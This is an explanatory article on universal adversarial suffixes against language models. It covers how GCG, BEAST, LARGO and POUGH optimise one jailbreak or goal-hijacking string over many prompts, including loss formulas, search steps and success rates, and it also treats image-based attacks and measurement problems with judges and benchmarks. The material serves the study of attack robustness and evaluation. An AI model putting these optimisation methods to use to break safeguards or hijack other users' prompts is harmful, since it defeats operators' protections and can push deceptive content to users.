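# Adversarial attacks on language models that work across prompts and batches, and why they are hard to defend against

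## Background: refusals, adversarial strings and three meanings of "batch"

An adversarial attack on a language model is an input designed to make the model behave in a way its developer tried to prevent. Many published attacks search for wording that gets a chatbot to answer one request it would otherwise refuse. But a single string of characters can also work on dozens of different requests, an attacker can keep a stock of strings and try them in turn, and one hostile question can change the answers to other questions the system handles alongside it.

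### Tokens, prompts and refusals

A language model is a program that continues text. It works in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, write the probability of a whole answer as a product. If the answer consists of the tokens $y_1$ to $y_H$, and $c$ stands for all the tokens before it, then

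$$p(y_1,\dots,y_H\mid c)=\prod_{t=1}^{H}p(y_t\mid c,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

If each token in a three-token opening has a probability of 0.9, the whole opening has a probability of about 0.73. An attacker can make a forbidden answer more probable by choosing some of the tokens in $c$, but cannot write the answer itself.

Those tokens are the prompt, the text the model receives before it starts to answer. A chatbot user writes only part of it. The operator's software places the user's message inside a chat template, a fixed format that marks whose turn it is, and usually puts a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) ahead of the message. The template ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. The model therefore receives the operator's instructions and the user's words as one run of tokens.

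A model trained only to continue internet text will continue harmful text too. Developers therefore add safety training, a further round of training on examples and ratings of good and bad replies. According to *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), this often gives the model a refusal mechanism, which means it identifies a request as harmful and replies with a refusal, declining to carry it out. Many operators also run filters outside the model that check its inputs and outputs.

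A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request that its developer trained it to refuse. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, state the attacker's task formally. For a harmful goal $G$, find a prompt $P$ such that

$$\mathrm{JUDGE}(\mathrm{LLM}(P),G)=\mathrm{True}$$

where $P$ may be any sequence of tokens of any length. Nothing in that condition requires $P$ to be readable. Early jailbreaks were readable all the same, because people wrote them by hand, with role-play, persuasion or translation into a rare language. An adversarial string is text that an attacker adds to a prompt for the same purpose, and it can be gibberish. At the end of the prompt it is a suffix, and the original request stands in front of it unchanged.

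How an attacker finds such a string depends on their access to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and can use them to compute gradients, which estimate how changing each token would raise or lower the probability of a chosen answer. They can also inspect the model's internal activations, including the refusal direction (the difference between its average activations on harmful and on harmless prompts). A black-box attacker can only send prompts and read replies, though some services also return token probabilities. Anyone can download an open-weight model and gain white-box access to it, so much of the danger to closed systems depends on whether a string found on an open model also works on them.

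### Measuring success across prompts

In a single-prompt attack, the attacker makes a string for one prompt and tests it on that prompt. Cross-prompt transfer means that the string also works on other prompts on the same model, and cross-model transfer means that it works on a model it was not made on. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, call these intra-model and inter-model transfer, and their inter-model transfer covers both the original prompt and new ones. A cross-model figure can therefore reflect the difficulty of changing the prompt as well as the model.

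The usual measure is the attack success rate, or ASR. For a suffix $s$, Ball and colleagues divide the number of prompts it jailbreaks by the number on which they tried it:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(s)=\frac{n^{s}_{\text{jailbroken}}}{n^{s}_{\text{total}}}$$

This is the string's universality. Many papers instead use ASR to mean the share of requests on which the attack succeeds when each request gets its own string. An invented example shows how much the two measures can differ. An attacker makes one string for each of four requests, then tries every string on every request.

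| | String A | String B | String C | String D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request A | works | works | fails | fails |
| Request B | fails | fails | fails | works |
| Request C | fails | works | works | fails |
| Request D | fails | works | fails | fails |

Testing each string only on its own request uses just the diagonal and gives an ASR of 50%. String B reaches 75% across all four requests, although it fails on the one it was made for. A strict test of cross-prompt transfer excludes that request, so B succeeds on all three that remain. An attacker who tries all four strings on every request reaches an ASR of 100%. Ball and colleagues found real suffixes like B, which failed on their own prompt but jailbroke others.

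The last of those figures counts a request as a success for the attacker if any of several attempts succeeds. It is called ASR@k when the attacker has $k$ attempts per prompt, and more attempts raise it by chance alone. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if each attempt independently succeeds 1% of the time, at least one of 90 attempts succeeds in about 60% of cases. Teams that test the safeguards of current models also use the term "universal jailbreak" for one method that gets full answers to every question, or nearly every question, in a fixed set, which is a higher bar than a high ASR.

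### Judges

A test can produce many thousands of replies, so researchers use an automated judge to assess each one. The judge may be a simple rule, a trained classifier or another language model.

One kind of judge, which is free and instant to run, checks replies for stock refusal phrases. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) counts a reply as a successful jailbreak if the provider has not blocked it, it has at least ten characters, and it contains none of 30 listed phrases. This method counts a refusal in unlisted words as a success, and a reply that apologises and then complies as a refusal. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the number of tokens the model may generate can shift an ASR measured by phrase matching by up to 30%.

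A reply can also contain no refusal and still be useless, which is a larger problem. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models, with 50 requests each, and scored the replies in three ways. One attack, which translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, ranked first of the eight by phrase matching but last by the judge model, which scored how specific and convincing each answer was. The researchers read the 50 replies selected from one of the models and found that 31 were just the request translated back into English.

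| Attack in Nguyen and colleagues | Phrase matching | Trained classifier | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested fictional scenes | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Optimised suffix | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Mean of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The table is poor evidence about which attack is best, because the attacks had unequal numbers of attempts and nobody had checked this judge model against human labels. It does strongly suggest that the choice of judge can determine the ranking. The judges differ in more than strictness, since the classifier scored translation far higher than the judge model did but scored the fictional scenes at zero.

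Comparisons with human labels mostly favour judge models over phrase matching. Chao and colleagues had three experts label 200 replies to jailbreak prompts, took the majority verdict on each, and added 100 harmless examples from another test set. On all 300, phrase matching agreed with the correct label 56.0% of the time and wrongly counted 64.2% of the non-jailbreaks as jailbreaks, while the open model Llama-3-70B agreed 90.7% of the time. On a separate sample of 100 replies, *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports 62% agreement for keyword matching and 92% for GPT-4. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found that phrase matching scored replies an average of 0.48 higher than humans did on a scale from 0 to 1, and tended to rank weak jailbreaks above strong ones.

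The better judges disagree partly about what should count as a success. Mazeika and colleagues want to separate a model's safety from its competence, so they count any clear attempt at the forbidden task, even a malicious program that would not run. Souly and colleagues want to measure how much the attacker gained. They give a refusal zero and otherwise average two ratings, for how specific and how convincing the answer is. Under their definition, the same broken program can fairly be a near-failure.

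Judge models that agree well with people on a validation sample may also agree less on replies produced by attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judge models with 6,642 human labels on replies from four models under five attack methods. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. People labelled only replies that an automatic judge had already marked harmful, which excludes the easy refusals, so the result does not show that judges are this unreliable on ordinary traffic. The result matters for attacks that make many attempts, because each extra reply is another chance for the judge to mark a harmless reply as harmful. Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar effect without any attack when they sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 a hundred times each. Phrase matching found at least one "success" for 100% of the requests, and the judge model did for 50%.

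### The common test sets

Universality is measured as the share of tested prompts on which a string works, so it also depends on which prompts are tested. AdvBench, one of three commonly used collections, was built by Zou and colleagues for their 2023 paper. It has 500 harmful strings for a model to reproduce exactly and about as many harmful instructions, on themes such as cybercrime, misinformation and threats. Many of the instructions are near-copies of each other. Souly and colleagues counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among the 520. A string that works on one of those will probably work on the others, which inflates its measured universality. Later studies often use a subset of 50 without the duplicates.

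JailbreakBench has 100 distinct harmful requests in ten categories, some of them from the other two sets, and pairs each with a harmless request on the same topic. The harmless requests help identify defences that look strong only because they refuse everything. HarmBench covers the widest range of tasks, with 510 behaviours. Of these, 110 involve images, 100 ask for copyrighted text, and another 100 come with background material, such as a profile of an invented person, that makes the request too specific for a search engine to answer. Its makers set aside 410 behaviours for testing and ask that nobody tune an attack or a defence on them.

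### Three kinds of batch

The word "batch" appears throughout the work on these attacks with three unrelated meanings.

A training batch is the group of prompts on which an attacker optimises a string. A locksmith who wants one key for 25 locks files the blank a little, tries it in every lock on the bench, and files again; the 25 locks are the training batch. The attack that belongs here is the universal suffix. The batch exists only on the attacker's computer, and the victim's system later receives a single prompt with the finished string attached. (Zou and colleagues also write "batch size" for the number of candidate edits they test at each step, which is a different quantity again.)

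A batch prompt is one prompt that contains several separate questions, which the model answers in one pass. For example, a shop owner might paste in ten customer reviews and ask whether each customer sounds satisfied. The model reads all ten as one text, so someone can attack the batch by planting an instruction in one review that changes what the model writes about the other nine.

A serving batch is a set of requests from different users that the provider's hardware processes together because this is cheaper than processing them one by one. The same chip may process one user's chemistry question and another's request for a soup recipe at the same time, but neither user's words enter the other's prompt. An attack on a serving batch therefore has to work through the shared computation, with one user's request changing the answer that another user receives.

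### From images to suffixes

The idea of one perturbation for many inputs comes from image recognition. Researchers already knew that a tiny change to a picture, computed for that picture, could make a classifier mislabel it. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, which appeared at a conference in 2017, looked for a single faint pattern $v$ that changes the label $\hat{k}$ of most images $x$:

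$$\Pr\big(\hat{k}(x+v)\neq\hat{k}(x)\big)\geq 1-\delta,\qquad \|v\|_p\leq\xi$$

Here $\xi$ limits the size of the pattern and $\delta$ is the share of images it may miss. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current pattern fails to fool the classifier, the algorithm adds the smallest change that gives that image a different label, then shrinks the total back within the limit. Patterns computed from 10,000 images fooled six networks on roughly 78% to 94% of images they had not used. The pattern made for VGG-19 fooled each of the other five networks more than half the time. As a defence, the researchers retrained a network on images carrying ten such patterns, but a new pattern computed against the retrained network still fooled it on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7%.

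Text is harder to attack this way because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) instead used gradients, averaged over a batch of examples, to estimate which whole-token swaps would help the attack most. Adding three words to the start of film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and a trigger made on a small version of the language model GPT-2 also worked on a larger one. These models had no safety training. Automatic searches had little success against later chatbots that did, and people wrote most jailbreaks by hand until 2023. That year, Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix on 25 harmful requests, and it made Llama-2-7B-Chat comply with 84% of 100 other requests.

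## How one string is optimised over many prompts

An automatic search produced the universal suffix of 2023. Such a search needs a score for comparing candidate strings and a rule for choosing which candidates to try. Optimising for many prompts instead of one changes the score but leaves the rule nearly the same.

### The loss on one prompt

Counting successes would make a poor score, because most candidates fail outright and the count gives no sign of which one came closest. Zou and colleagues instead measured how probable a compliant opening is. This is a phrase that agrees to the request and repeats it, such as "Sure, here is" followed by the thing the user asked for. If $x$ is the request, $s$ the adversarial string, $\oplus$ the joining of the two and $y^{*}$ the opening, the loss is

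$$\mathcal{L}(x\oplus s)=-\log p(y^{*}\mid x\oplus s)$$

A lower loss means a more probable opening. An opening with a probability of 0.73 has a loss of about 0.3, and one with a probability of 0.08 has a loss of about 2.5.

The attacker targets only the opening of the response because a model that has begun to comply will probably continue. To target a complete harmful answer, the attacker would have to choose one of many suitable wordings, and that wording would fit only one request. The opening has to repeat the request because a string could make a bare "Sure" very probable just by changing the subject, and the model would then answer a different question.

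### The pooled loss

To make one string for many prompts, the attacker gives each prompt $x_j$ in the training batch its own opening $y^{*}_j$, attaches the same string to all of them and adds up the losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pool}}(s)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}-\log p(y^{*}_{j}\mid x_j\oplus s)$$

Some papers divide the sum by $m$, the number of prompts. This does not change which string scores best on a given set of prompts.

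An invented example shows how pooling can change the choice. Two candidate strings have these losses on three prompts:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| String B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

A search on the first prompt alone picks A. The pooled search picks B, even though A is better on two of the three prompts. A gives the three compliant openings probabilities of 82%, 74% and 8%, while B gives them 50%, 45% and 41%. On average, A would produce more compliant openings, about 1.6 out of three against 1.4 for B. B wins because adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the pooled loss reflects the chance that all three openings are compliant at once, which is 5% for A and 9% for B. The pooled loss therefore heavily penalises a string for any prompt on which it almost never works. This suits an attacker who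 wants a single string for every prompt, but an attacker who can keep several strings has less reason to discard A.

### Greedy coordinate gradient search

The loss ranks candidates but does not produce them. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so even a 20-token suffix allows 640,000 different single-token swaps, and testing each one on every prompt would take far too long. Zou and colleagues' method, greedy coordinate gradient search or GCG, uses gradients to make a shortlist and then tests part of it. In outline, each step goes as follows:

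1. For every prompt currently in the training batch, compute the gradient of the loss for every possible token at each position in the suffix. Shrink any very large gradient, so that no single prompt dominates, and add the gradients together.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most promising totals. For a 20-token suffix this leaves 5,120 swaps.
3. Choose 512 of these swaps at random, make each in its own copy of the suffix, and run the model on all current prompts to find the copy's true pooled loss.
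4. Keep the copy with the lowest loss. If it succeeds on all current prompts, add the next prompt to the batch. Then start again.

The third step is necessary because the gradient is reliable only for very small changes, and replacing one token with another is a large change. The search is called "greedy" because it always takes the best swap it has tested, and "coordinate" because it changes one position at a time.

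The search starts with a single prompt in the training batch and gradually adds more. In the toy example, it would select A while the batch contained only the first two prompts, then switch to B once the third was added. Zou and colleagues found that this gave better results than optimising on all the prompts from the start.

Most of these techniques already existed. The earlier AutoPrompt method also used gradients to shortlist tokens, but it chose one position before each step and tested swaps only there. With the same number of candidates per step and the same 25 training requests, AutoPrompt's suffix worked on 35% of the held-out requests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 84% for GCG's.

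GCG is still slow, and later work has mostly tried to speed it up. In *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, Li, Hao and colleagues (2024) followed 1,000 steps of the search and found that the swaps it selected usually replaced tokens with a positive gradient, meaning that those tokens were keeping the loss high. Their version searches only at such positions and changes several at once. It ran up to 1.5 times as fast, and when each of 50 requests had its own suffix, it raised the success rate on Llama 2 from 54% to 74%.

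### Training prompts and held-out prompts

Optimising a string on a batch of prompts is like training a model on data, and it can overfit in the same way. The string may exploit peculiarities of the training prompts and fail on others. Comparing its success on the training prompts with its success on prompts left out of the search shows whether it has overfitted.

Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute*, ran this test with a gradient-free search called BEAST. BEAST builds the suffix from left to right. At each step it holds a small set of partial suffixes, samples several next tokens for each from the model's predictions, and keeps the extended suffixes with the lowest loss. To attack several prompts at once, it sums the model's next-token scores across the prompts before sampling, then sums the losses to choose which suffixes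 to keep. They optimised two suffixes, each on ten requests, and tested both on 80 others.

| Search | Model | Training prompts | Success on training prompts | Success on held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 25 | 88% | 84% |
| GCG | Vicuna-7B | 25 | 100% | 98% |
| BEAST | Vicuna-7B | 10 | 95% | 84.4% |
| BEAST | Vicuna-13B | 10 | 80% | 68.1% |

These are historical results on models from 2023. In every row, the string succeeds less often on new prompts than on its training prompts, but keeps most of its success rate. The loss is larger with ten training prompts than with 25, which would fit with more prompts reducing overfitting, but the two searches differ in too many other ways to confirm this. Both tests probably understate the loss because they take training and held-out requests from AdvBench, which contains near-copies, so some held-out requests closely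 resemble training requests. BEAST's judge was also lenient, counting a success if any of five replies to a prompt lacked a refusal phrase.

A string can overfit to the models it is optimised on, as well as to the prompts. When Zou and colleagues optimised a suffix on four open models, its success on other models rose during the first half of the search, then began to fall while the loss on the original four barely changed.

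Each GCG row in the table also depends on a single suffix. When the same search made a separate suffix for each of 100 requests, it succeeded on only 56% of them on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a lower rate than the one pooled suffix achieved. This is surprising because optimising a suffix for one prompt is easier than optimising it for many. One possible explanation is luck, since the 56% averages over 100 searches, some of which got stuck, while the pooled figure comes from one search that may have gone well.

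Later evidence shows that an optimised string's success can depend heavily on luck. *Guiding not Forcing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) optimised one string on 20 HarmBench questions and tested it on the standard set of 200, repeating the whole process three times. With a slightly adapted GCG on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average success rate was 31.5%, with a standard deviation of 27.6 points. A single run could have made the model look either nearly immune or highly vulnerable.

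Yang and colleagues blame the fixed opening. A model that would comply may start in its own words or with its own formatting, and the loss then keeps pushing it towards a phrase that the attacker does not need. They put the desired opening into the prompt to make the model more likely to use it, and they computed the loss only on the first few tokens. Together the changes raised average success to 85.2% and cut the standard deviation to 0.3 points. The first change alone gave 51.0% and the second alone 25.8%, and in both cases results still varied widely between runs. A weak result from a pooled search may therefore reflect a badly chosen target phrase, so on its own it is weak evidence that the model is robust.

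### Searching outside the vocabulary

Much of GCG's difficulty comes from having to move between whole tokens. *LARGO* (Li, Wang and Mao, 2025) avoids this by optimising the vectors into which a model converts tokens, since a vector can change by a tiny amount. It places a block of adjustable vectors after the request and improves them with ordinary gradient steps. For a universal attack, it averages the loss over a random batch of ten queries. Users cannot type vectors, so LARGO then has the model itself "summarise" the block in words. It tries the resulting text as a suffix, converts the text back into vectors and repeats the process up to 15 times.

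The suffixes look like harmless passages on unrelated subjects. Their perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model, averaged 18.5 for Llama-2-7B, compared with 1,094 for GCG's suffixes. The optimisation does more than add a distracting paragraph, since passages that Li and colleagues had the models generate from random vectors jailbroke at most 5.5% of requests.

The LARGO experiments also measured how much less successful an attack is when it uses one string for every prompt. The pooled figures below come from ten training prompts and 200 test prompts.

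| Model | LARGO, one string per request | LARGO, one string for all | GCG, one string per request | GCG, one string for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 42.0% | 22.0% | 39.0% | 9.5% |
| Llama-2-13B | 51.0% | 20.5% | 20.0% | 5.5% |
| Phi-3-4B | 79.0% | 20.0% | 54.5% | 8.0% |

Here the pooled string does much worse than the tailored ones, the reverse of what Zou and colleagues found on Llama 2. GCG's pooled rate on the 7-billion-parameter model is also far below the original 84%. Part of the reason may be that Li and colleagues trained on ten prompts instead of 25 and gave GCG the suffix length and number of rounds they used for LARGO, which may not suit a token-by-token search. Their judge was also stricter, requiring a reply to contain keywords from the request and no refusal phrase. LARGO's pooled figures are probably a little high because the procedure tries each new suffix on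 the test prompts and keeps the best one, so these prompts are not truly held out.

### How many prompts, and which ones

A standard result from learning theory gives a rough idea of what extra prompts should achieve. Fu, Liu and colleagues, in *Say What I Want! Prompt-Agnostic Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision Language Models*, state it for attacks that pool their loss over $N$ training prompts:

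$$J_{\text{test}}\leq J_{\text{train}}+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{C}{N}}\right)$$

$J_{\text{train}}$ and $J_{\text{test}}$ are the average losses on training prompts and on new ones, and $C$ measures how flexible the perturbation is, so a longer string has a larger $C$. Using four times as many prompts halves the last term. Adding prompts should therefore help most at first and less later, provided the training prompts are a fair sample of those the string will be used on.

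The most direct test of this comes from goal hijacking, in which the attacker makes a model ignore the user's question and return a fixed message, such as a false security warning with a link. The users are innocent, so the attacker has to get the string into their prompts, for instance through an application that passes those prompts to the model. *Efficient Universal Goal Hijacking with Semantics-guided Prompt Organization* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces POUGH, a method that finds one suffix for all users. It minimises the same pooled loss as before, but with the same target for every prompt. An attack counts as successful only if the reply matches the attacker's message exactly, so the results do not depend on a judge's opinion.

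On Llama 2, POUGH's suffixes hijacked an average of 93.4% of 1,000 prompts not used in the search, across ten target messages. Suffixes that GCG made on one prompt hijacked 0.84%, and a plain written instruction to ignore the question and print the warning worked on 6.3%. Some jailbreak strings made on one prompt are universal, however.

For one of the ten messages, Huang and colleagues varied the number of training prompts:

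| Training prompts | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on test prompts (rounded) | 46% | 75% | 76% | 87% | 93% | 86% | 91% | 88% |

Success rises steeply up to about 40 prompts and then stops rising. The peak at 50 probably means little, because when the researchers drew 50 training prompts at random five times, success ranged from 80.0% to 90.1%. That spread is about as wide as the differences at the right-hand end of the table.

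The choice of prompts can matter more than their number. In an extreme case, Huang and colleagues trained a suffix on 50 rewordings of a single request for health advice, and it worked on only 5% of the test prompts. Fifty near-copies carry little more information than one prompt and are not a fair sample of what users ask. POUGH therefore selects training prompts whose meanings differ as much as possible. This gave a success rate of 92.6%, against an average of 84.3% for the five random draws. Deliberately choosing similar prompts from the same varied pool still gave 82.8%, so an attacker who starts with ordinary, varied prompts does not need to select them very carefully.

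Extra prompts also make each search step slower. On the researchers' hardware, a step took about 4.6 seconds with one prompt in the batch and about 191 seconds with 50. Most of the increase came from scoring the candidates, which went from 2.9 to 146 seconds because the search has to run the model on every combination of candidate and prompt. Computing the gradients rose from 0.4 to 6.1 seconds. At that speed, 1,000 steps with all 50 prompts would take more than two days.

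POUGH and GCG both add prompts one at a time, but POUGH adds them sooner, bringing in the next prompt once the suffix works on 80% of the current ones. The researchers argue that requiring complete success encourages overfitting. POUGH also starts with the prompts closest in meaning to the target message, which made the search converge faster than any of ten random orders did. Huang and colleagues measured the total work by adding up the number of prompts in use at each step. POUGH needed 5,626 on average. An earlier method that used all the prompts at every step had reached only 54.3% average success when they stopped it at 25,000, after about a day. Its success rate ranged from 0% to 94% depending on the message, so it might have caught up with more time.

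### Suffixes that lower a classifier's accuracy

Pooling also works when the attacker only wants the model to be wrong. Many developers use language models as classifiers, for example to decide whether a review is positive or whether two sentences mean the same thing. Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation*, looked for suffixes of four to ten tokens that would disrupt such decisions on any input. They raised the average loss on the correct label instead of lowering the loss on a chosen opening. Each batch mixed 32 examples from five tasks. They also corrected for labels that the model favours before it has seen any input, and barred label words from the suffix so that it could not succeed just by containing "yes".

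The search replaces each token with a set of adjustable probabilities over the whole vocabulary. Gradient steps change these probabilities smoothly, and the search finally takes the most probable token at each position. On the small model Qwen2-1.5B, with no worked examples in the prompt, a four-token suffix reduced accuracy on all five tasks, by between 5.5 percentage points for judging whether one sentence follows from another and 28.1 points for recognising paraphrases, where accuracy had been 77%. Four-token suffixes from three older methods reduced accuracy by no more than three points on any task. Longer suffixes were no better, and the ten-token one reduced accuracy less than the four-token one on every task.

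On four of the five tasks, the model's corrected score for the right label went up, although the search was designed to lower it. Accuracy still fell, but it is unclear whether it fell for the intended reason.

### Images that mislead under many questions

If a model accepts images, the attacker can put the perturbation in an image and let the user write the text. For example, the attacker might post a slightly altered photograph and invite people to try it on their chatbot. The attacker cannot know what people will ask, so the photograph has to make the model produce the chosen word whatever the question. Fu and colleagues optimised images on 65 training prompts and tested them on 285 others, which included questions and requests to caption or classify the image. They limited the change in each colour value to at most 16 steps on a scale of 255.

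They compared four methods. The first optimises the picture on one prompt, and the second pools the loss over several. The third, CroPA, is an earlier method that, by their account, also alters the internal representation of the prompts so as to make the attacker's word less likely, which forces the picture to overcome harder prompts than the real ones. The fourth is their own prompt-agnostic attack, PAA. These are the success rates when the chosen word was "unknown":

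| Model | One training prompt | Several training prompts | CroPA | PAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 21.5% | 46.0% | 49.5% | 100% |
| InstructBLIP | 9.0% | 46.0% | 45.0% | 99.5% |
| OpenFlamingo | 10.5% | 2.75% | 12.5% | 83.75% |
| LLaVA | 0.25% | 14.5% | 18.5% | 23.25% |

(One figure in the paper labels the BLIP-2 numbers as InstructBLIP's, but the full results assign them as above.) Pooling helped on three of the models and hurt on OpenFlamingo. Fu and colleagues attribute such weak results to conflict between prompts, because prompts with very different meanings call for different changes to the picture. They found that the gradient at one step often pointed against the gradient at the step before, so later steps undid earlier progress. PAA splits the prompts into small groups, takes several trial steps on each group, and adds up all the gradients before changing the real picture.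 Its gradients conflicted less, and its loss fell faster.

The evidence for conflicting gradients is reasonable, but the explanation for it is less convincing. Fu and colleagues argue that a small perturbation overfits because it has too little capacity to suit many different prompts. But by their own formula, a less flexible perturbation has a smaller $C$ and should overfit less. Too little capacity would normally cause underfitting, with poor results on the training prompts themselves. PAA also computes many more gradients for each change to the picture. Fu and colleagues acknowledge the extra computation, but their comparison does not show how well the other methods would do with the same amount.

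Research on the reverse problem also suggests that simply pooling more examples has limits. Zeng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *GhostPrompt*, looked for one text suffix that makes a model give a chosen reply whatever picture the user supplies. When they pooled the loss over 1,000 pictures, success rose quickly and then levelled off at a fairly low rate. Their own method alternates between two steps. It alters the pictures to make the current suffix fail as badly as possible, then improves the suffix on those altered pictures:

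$$\min_{s}\ \mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\max_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}(v+\delta,\,s)\Big]$$

Here $v$ is a picture, $\delta$ the alteration and $s$ the suffix. When the chosen reply was "too late", the suffix worked on 58% of a set of everyday photographs with MiniGPT-4, compared with 39% for a suffix made by ordinary pooling. The difference was much smaller on LLaVA, at 34% compared with 30%. CroPA uses the same idea with the roles of text and image exchanged.

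## How far a string made for one prompt works on others

In POUGH's experiments, suffixes that GCG optimised on a single prompt hijacked fewer than 1% of the other prompts, which suggests that an attacker who wants one string for every prompt has to optimise it on many. With jailbreaks, however, a search on only one harmful request sometimes produces a string that works on most of the other requests in a test set. Researchers disagree about how often this happens, partly because they count it differently.

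### Three rates from one grid

The most direct test comes from Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*. (They are a different team from the one behind POUGH.) They took 50 requests from AdvBench, ran GCG separately on each to get 50 suffixes, and tried every suffix on every request. For each model this gives a grid of 2,500 outcomes. Let $J_{ij}$ be 1 if the string made for request $j$ works on request $i$, and 0 if it fails. With $N$ requests, the grid gives three success rates:

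$$\text{own}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}J_{ii},\qquad \text{average}=\frac{1}{N^{2}}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}J_{ij},\qquad \text{best}=\max_{j}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}J_{ij}$$

The own-request rate uses only the diagonal of the grid, as single-prompt tests do. The average rate is the success rate an attacker should expect from using one randomly chosen string on every request. The best-string rate is what an attacker gets by testing all the strings and keeping the most successful one, so it is that string's universality.

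Here is an invented grid with four requests, where string 1 was made for request 1, and so on:

| | String 1 | String 2 | String 3 | String 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request 1 | works | fails | works | fails |
| Request 2 | works | fails | fails | fails |
| Request 3 | fails | works | fails | works |
| Request 4 | works | fails | fails | fails |

Only string 1 succeeds on its own request, so the own-request rate is 25%. Six of the 16 string-request pairs succeed, so the average rate is 37.5%. String 1 works on three of the four requests, so the best-string rate is 75%. An attacker who tried all four strings on every request would succeed on 100% of them.

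In this test, strings succeeded more often on other requests than on the ones they were made for. They worked in five of the 12 pairings with other requests (42%), which is why the average is, unexpectedly, higher than the own-request rate.

### Fifty strings on fifty requests

Huang and colleagues found the same odd pattern in real models. They had expected the own-request rate to be the highest of the three, as earlier work on adversarial examples would suggest, but it was the lowest. The best string did best and the average came in between. These are the rates when the strings stayed on the model they were made on:

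| Model | Each string on its own request | Best single string on all 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 34% | 88% |
| Llama-3 | 2% | 18% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 22% | 82% |
| Mistral-v0.2 | 20% | 92% |
| Vicuna-v1.5 | 54% | 80% |

One of the 50 strings tried on Llama-3 worked on nine requests. A conventional test of the same strings would have found one success in 50, and the testers might have concluded that the model was nearly immune.

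The right-hand column somewhat overstates how well the best string works, because the researchers chose it using the same requests they scored it on. Even if all 50 strings were equally good, one would score highest by luck. If each string had a 34% chance of working on any Llama-2 request, the best of the 50 would score about 49%. If the chance were 50%, the best would score about 66%. Luck therefore accounts for some of the increase on Llama-2, but it can hardly produce 88%. On Llama-3, if each string had a 2% chance, the best of the 50 would score about 8%, less than half the observed score.

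Huang and colleagues also tested the best Llama-2 string on 50 requests from a different collection that had not been used to make or choose it. Its success rate fell only from 88% to 80%.

The effect also appears with a gradient-based search other than GCG, designed to produce more readable strings. On Vicuna, the success rate was 6% for strings used on their own requests and 18% for the best string.

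### Why strings do badly on their own requests

Huang and colleagues give three explanations, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The first is that the search is noisy. When the researchers restarted GCG with ten different random seeds, the number of requests each resulting string jailbroke varied a great deal. If GCG always found the best possible string for a request, no other string could beat it there, so the best-string rate could never exceed the own-request rate. But even a search that fully minimised the loss could miss the best string, because the loss covers only an opening phrase and the judge assesses the whole reply. A string with the lowest possible loss could still produce a reply that agrees to help and then refuses.

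Noise explains why the best of 50 strings is so much better than a typical one, but not why the strings' average success rate is higher than their success rate on the requests they were optimised on. A search that goes badly should produce a string that is weak on every request, but still somewhat better on the one it was optimised on.

The second explanation is that some requests are better starting points than others. The researchers ranked the Llama-2 requests by how well their strings worked in one run, then compared the top five with the bottom five over ten runs with different seeds. Strings made from the top five worked significantly better. Repeating the search matters because a request could reach the top five in a single run by luck. An attacker would still find this hard to use, since the requests that produced the strongest strings varied from seed to seed.

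The third explanation, a poorly conditioned objective, is the one that could account for the odd ordering. The search may get stuck because of the particular opening phrase it is trying to produce, in which case working on a similar request can give a better result. To test this, Huang and colleagues replaced the standard opening with text that the model itself would write if it did not refuse, and added a penalty based on the refusal direction to the search objective. On Llama-3, the own-request rate rose from 2% to 58%. The penalty accounts for most of the gain, since the rate was already 50% with the penalty and the standard opening. The standard objective was therefore missing many successes. The test doesn't directly show why other requests should make better training material, and the researchers call their checks partial.

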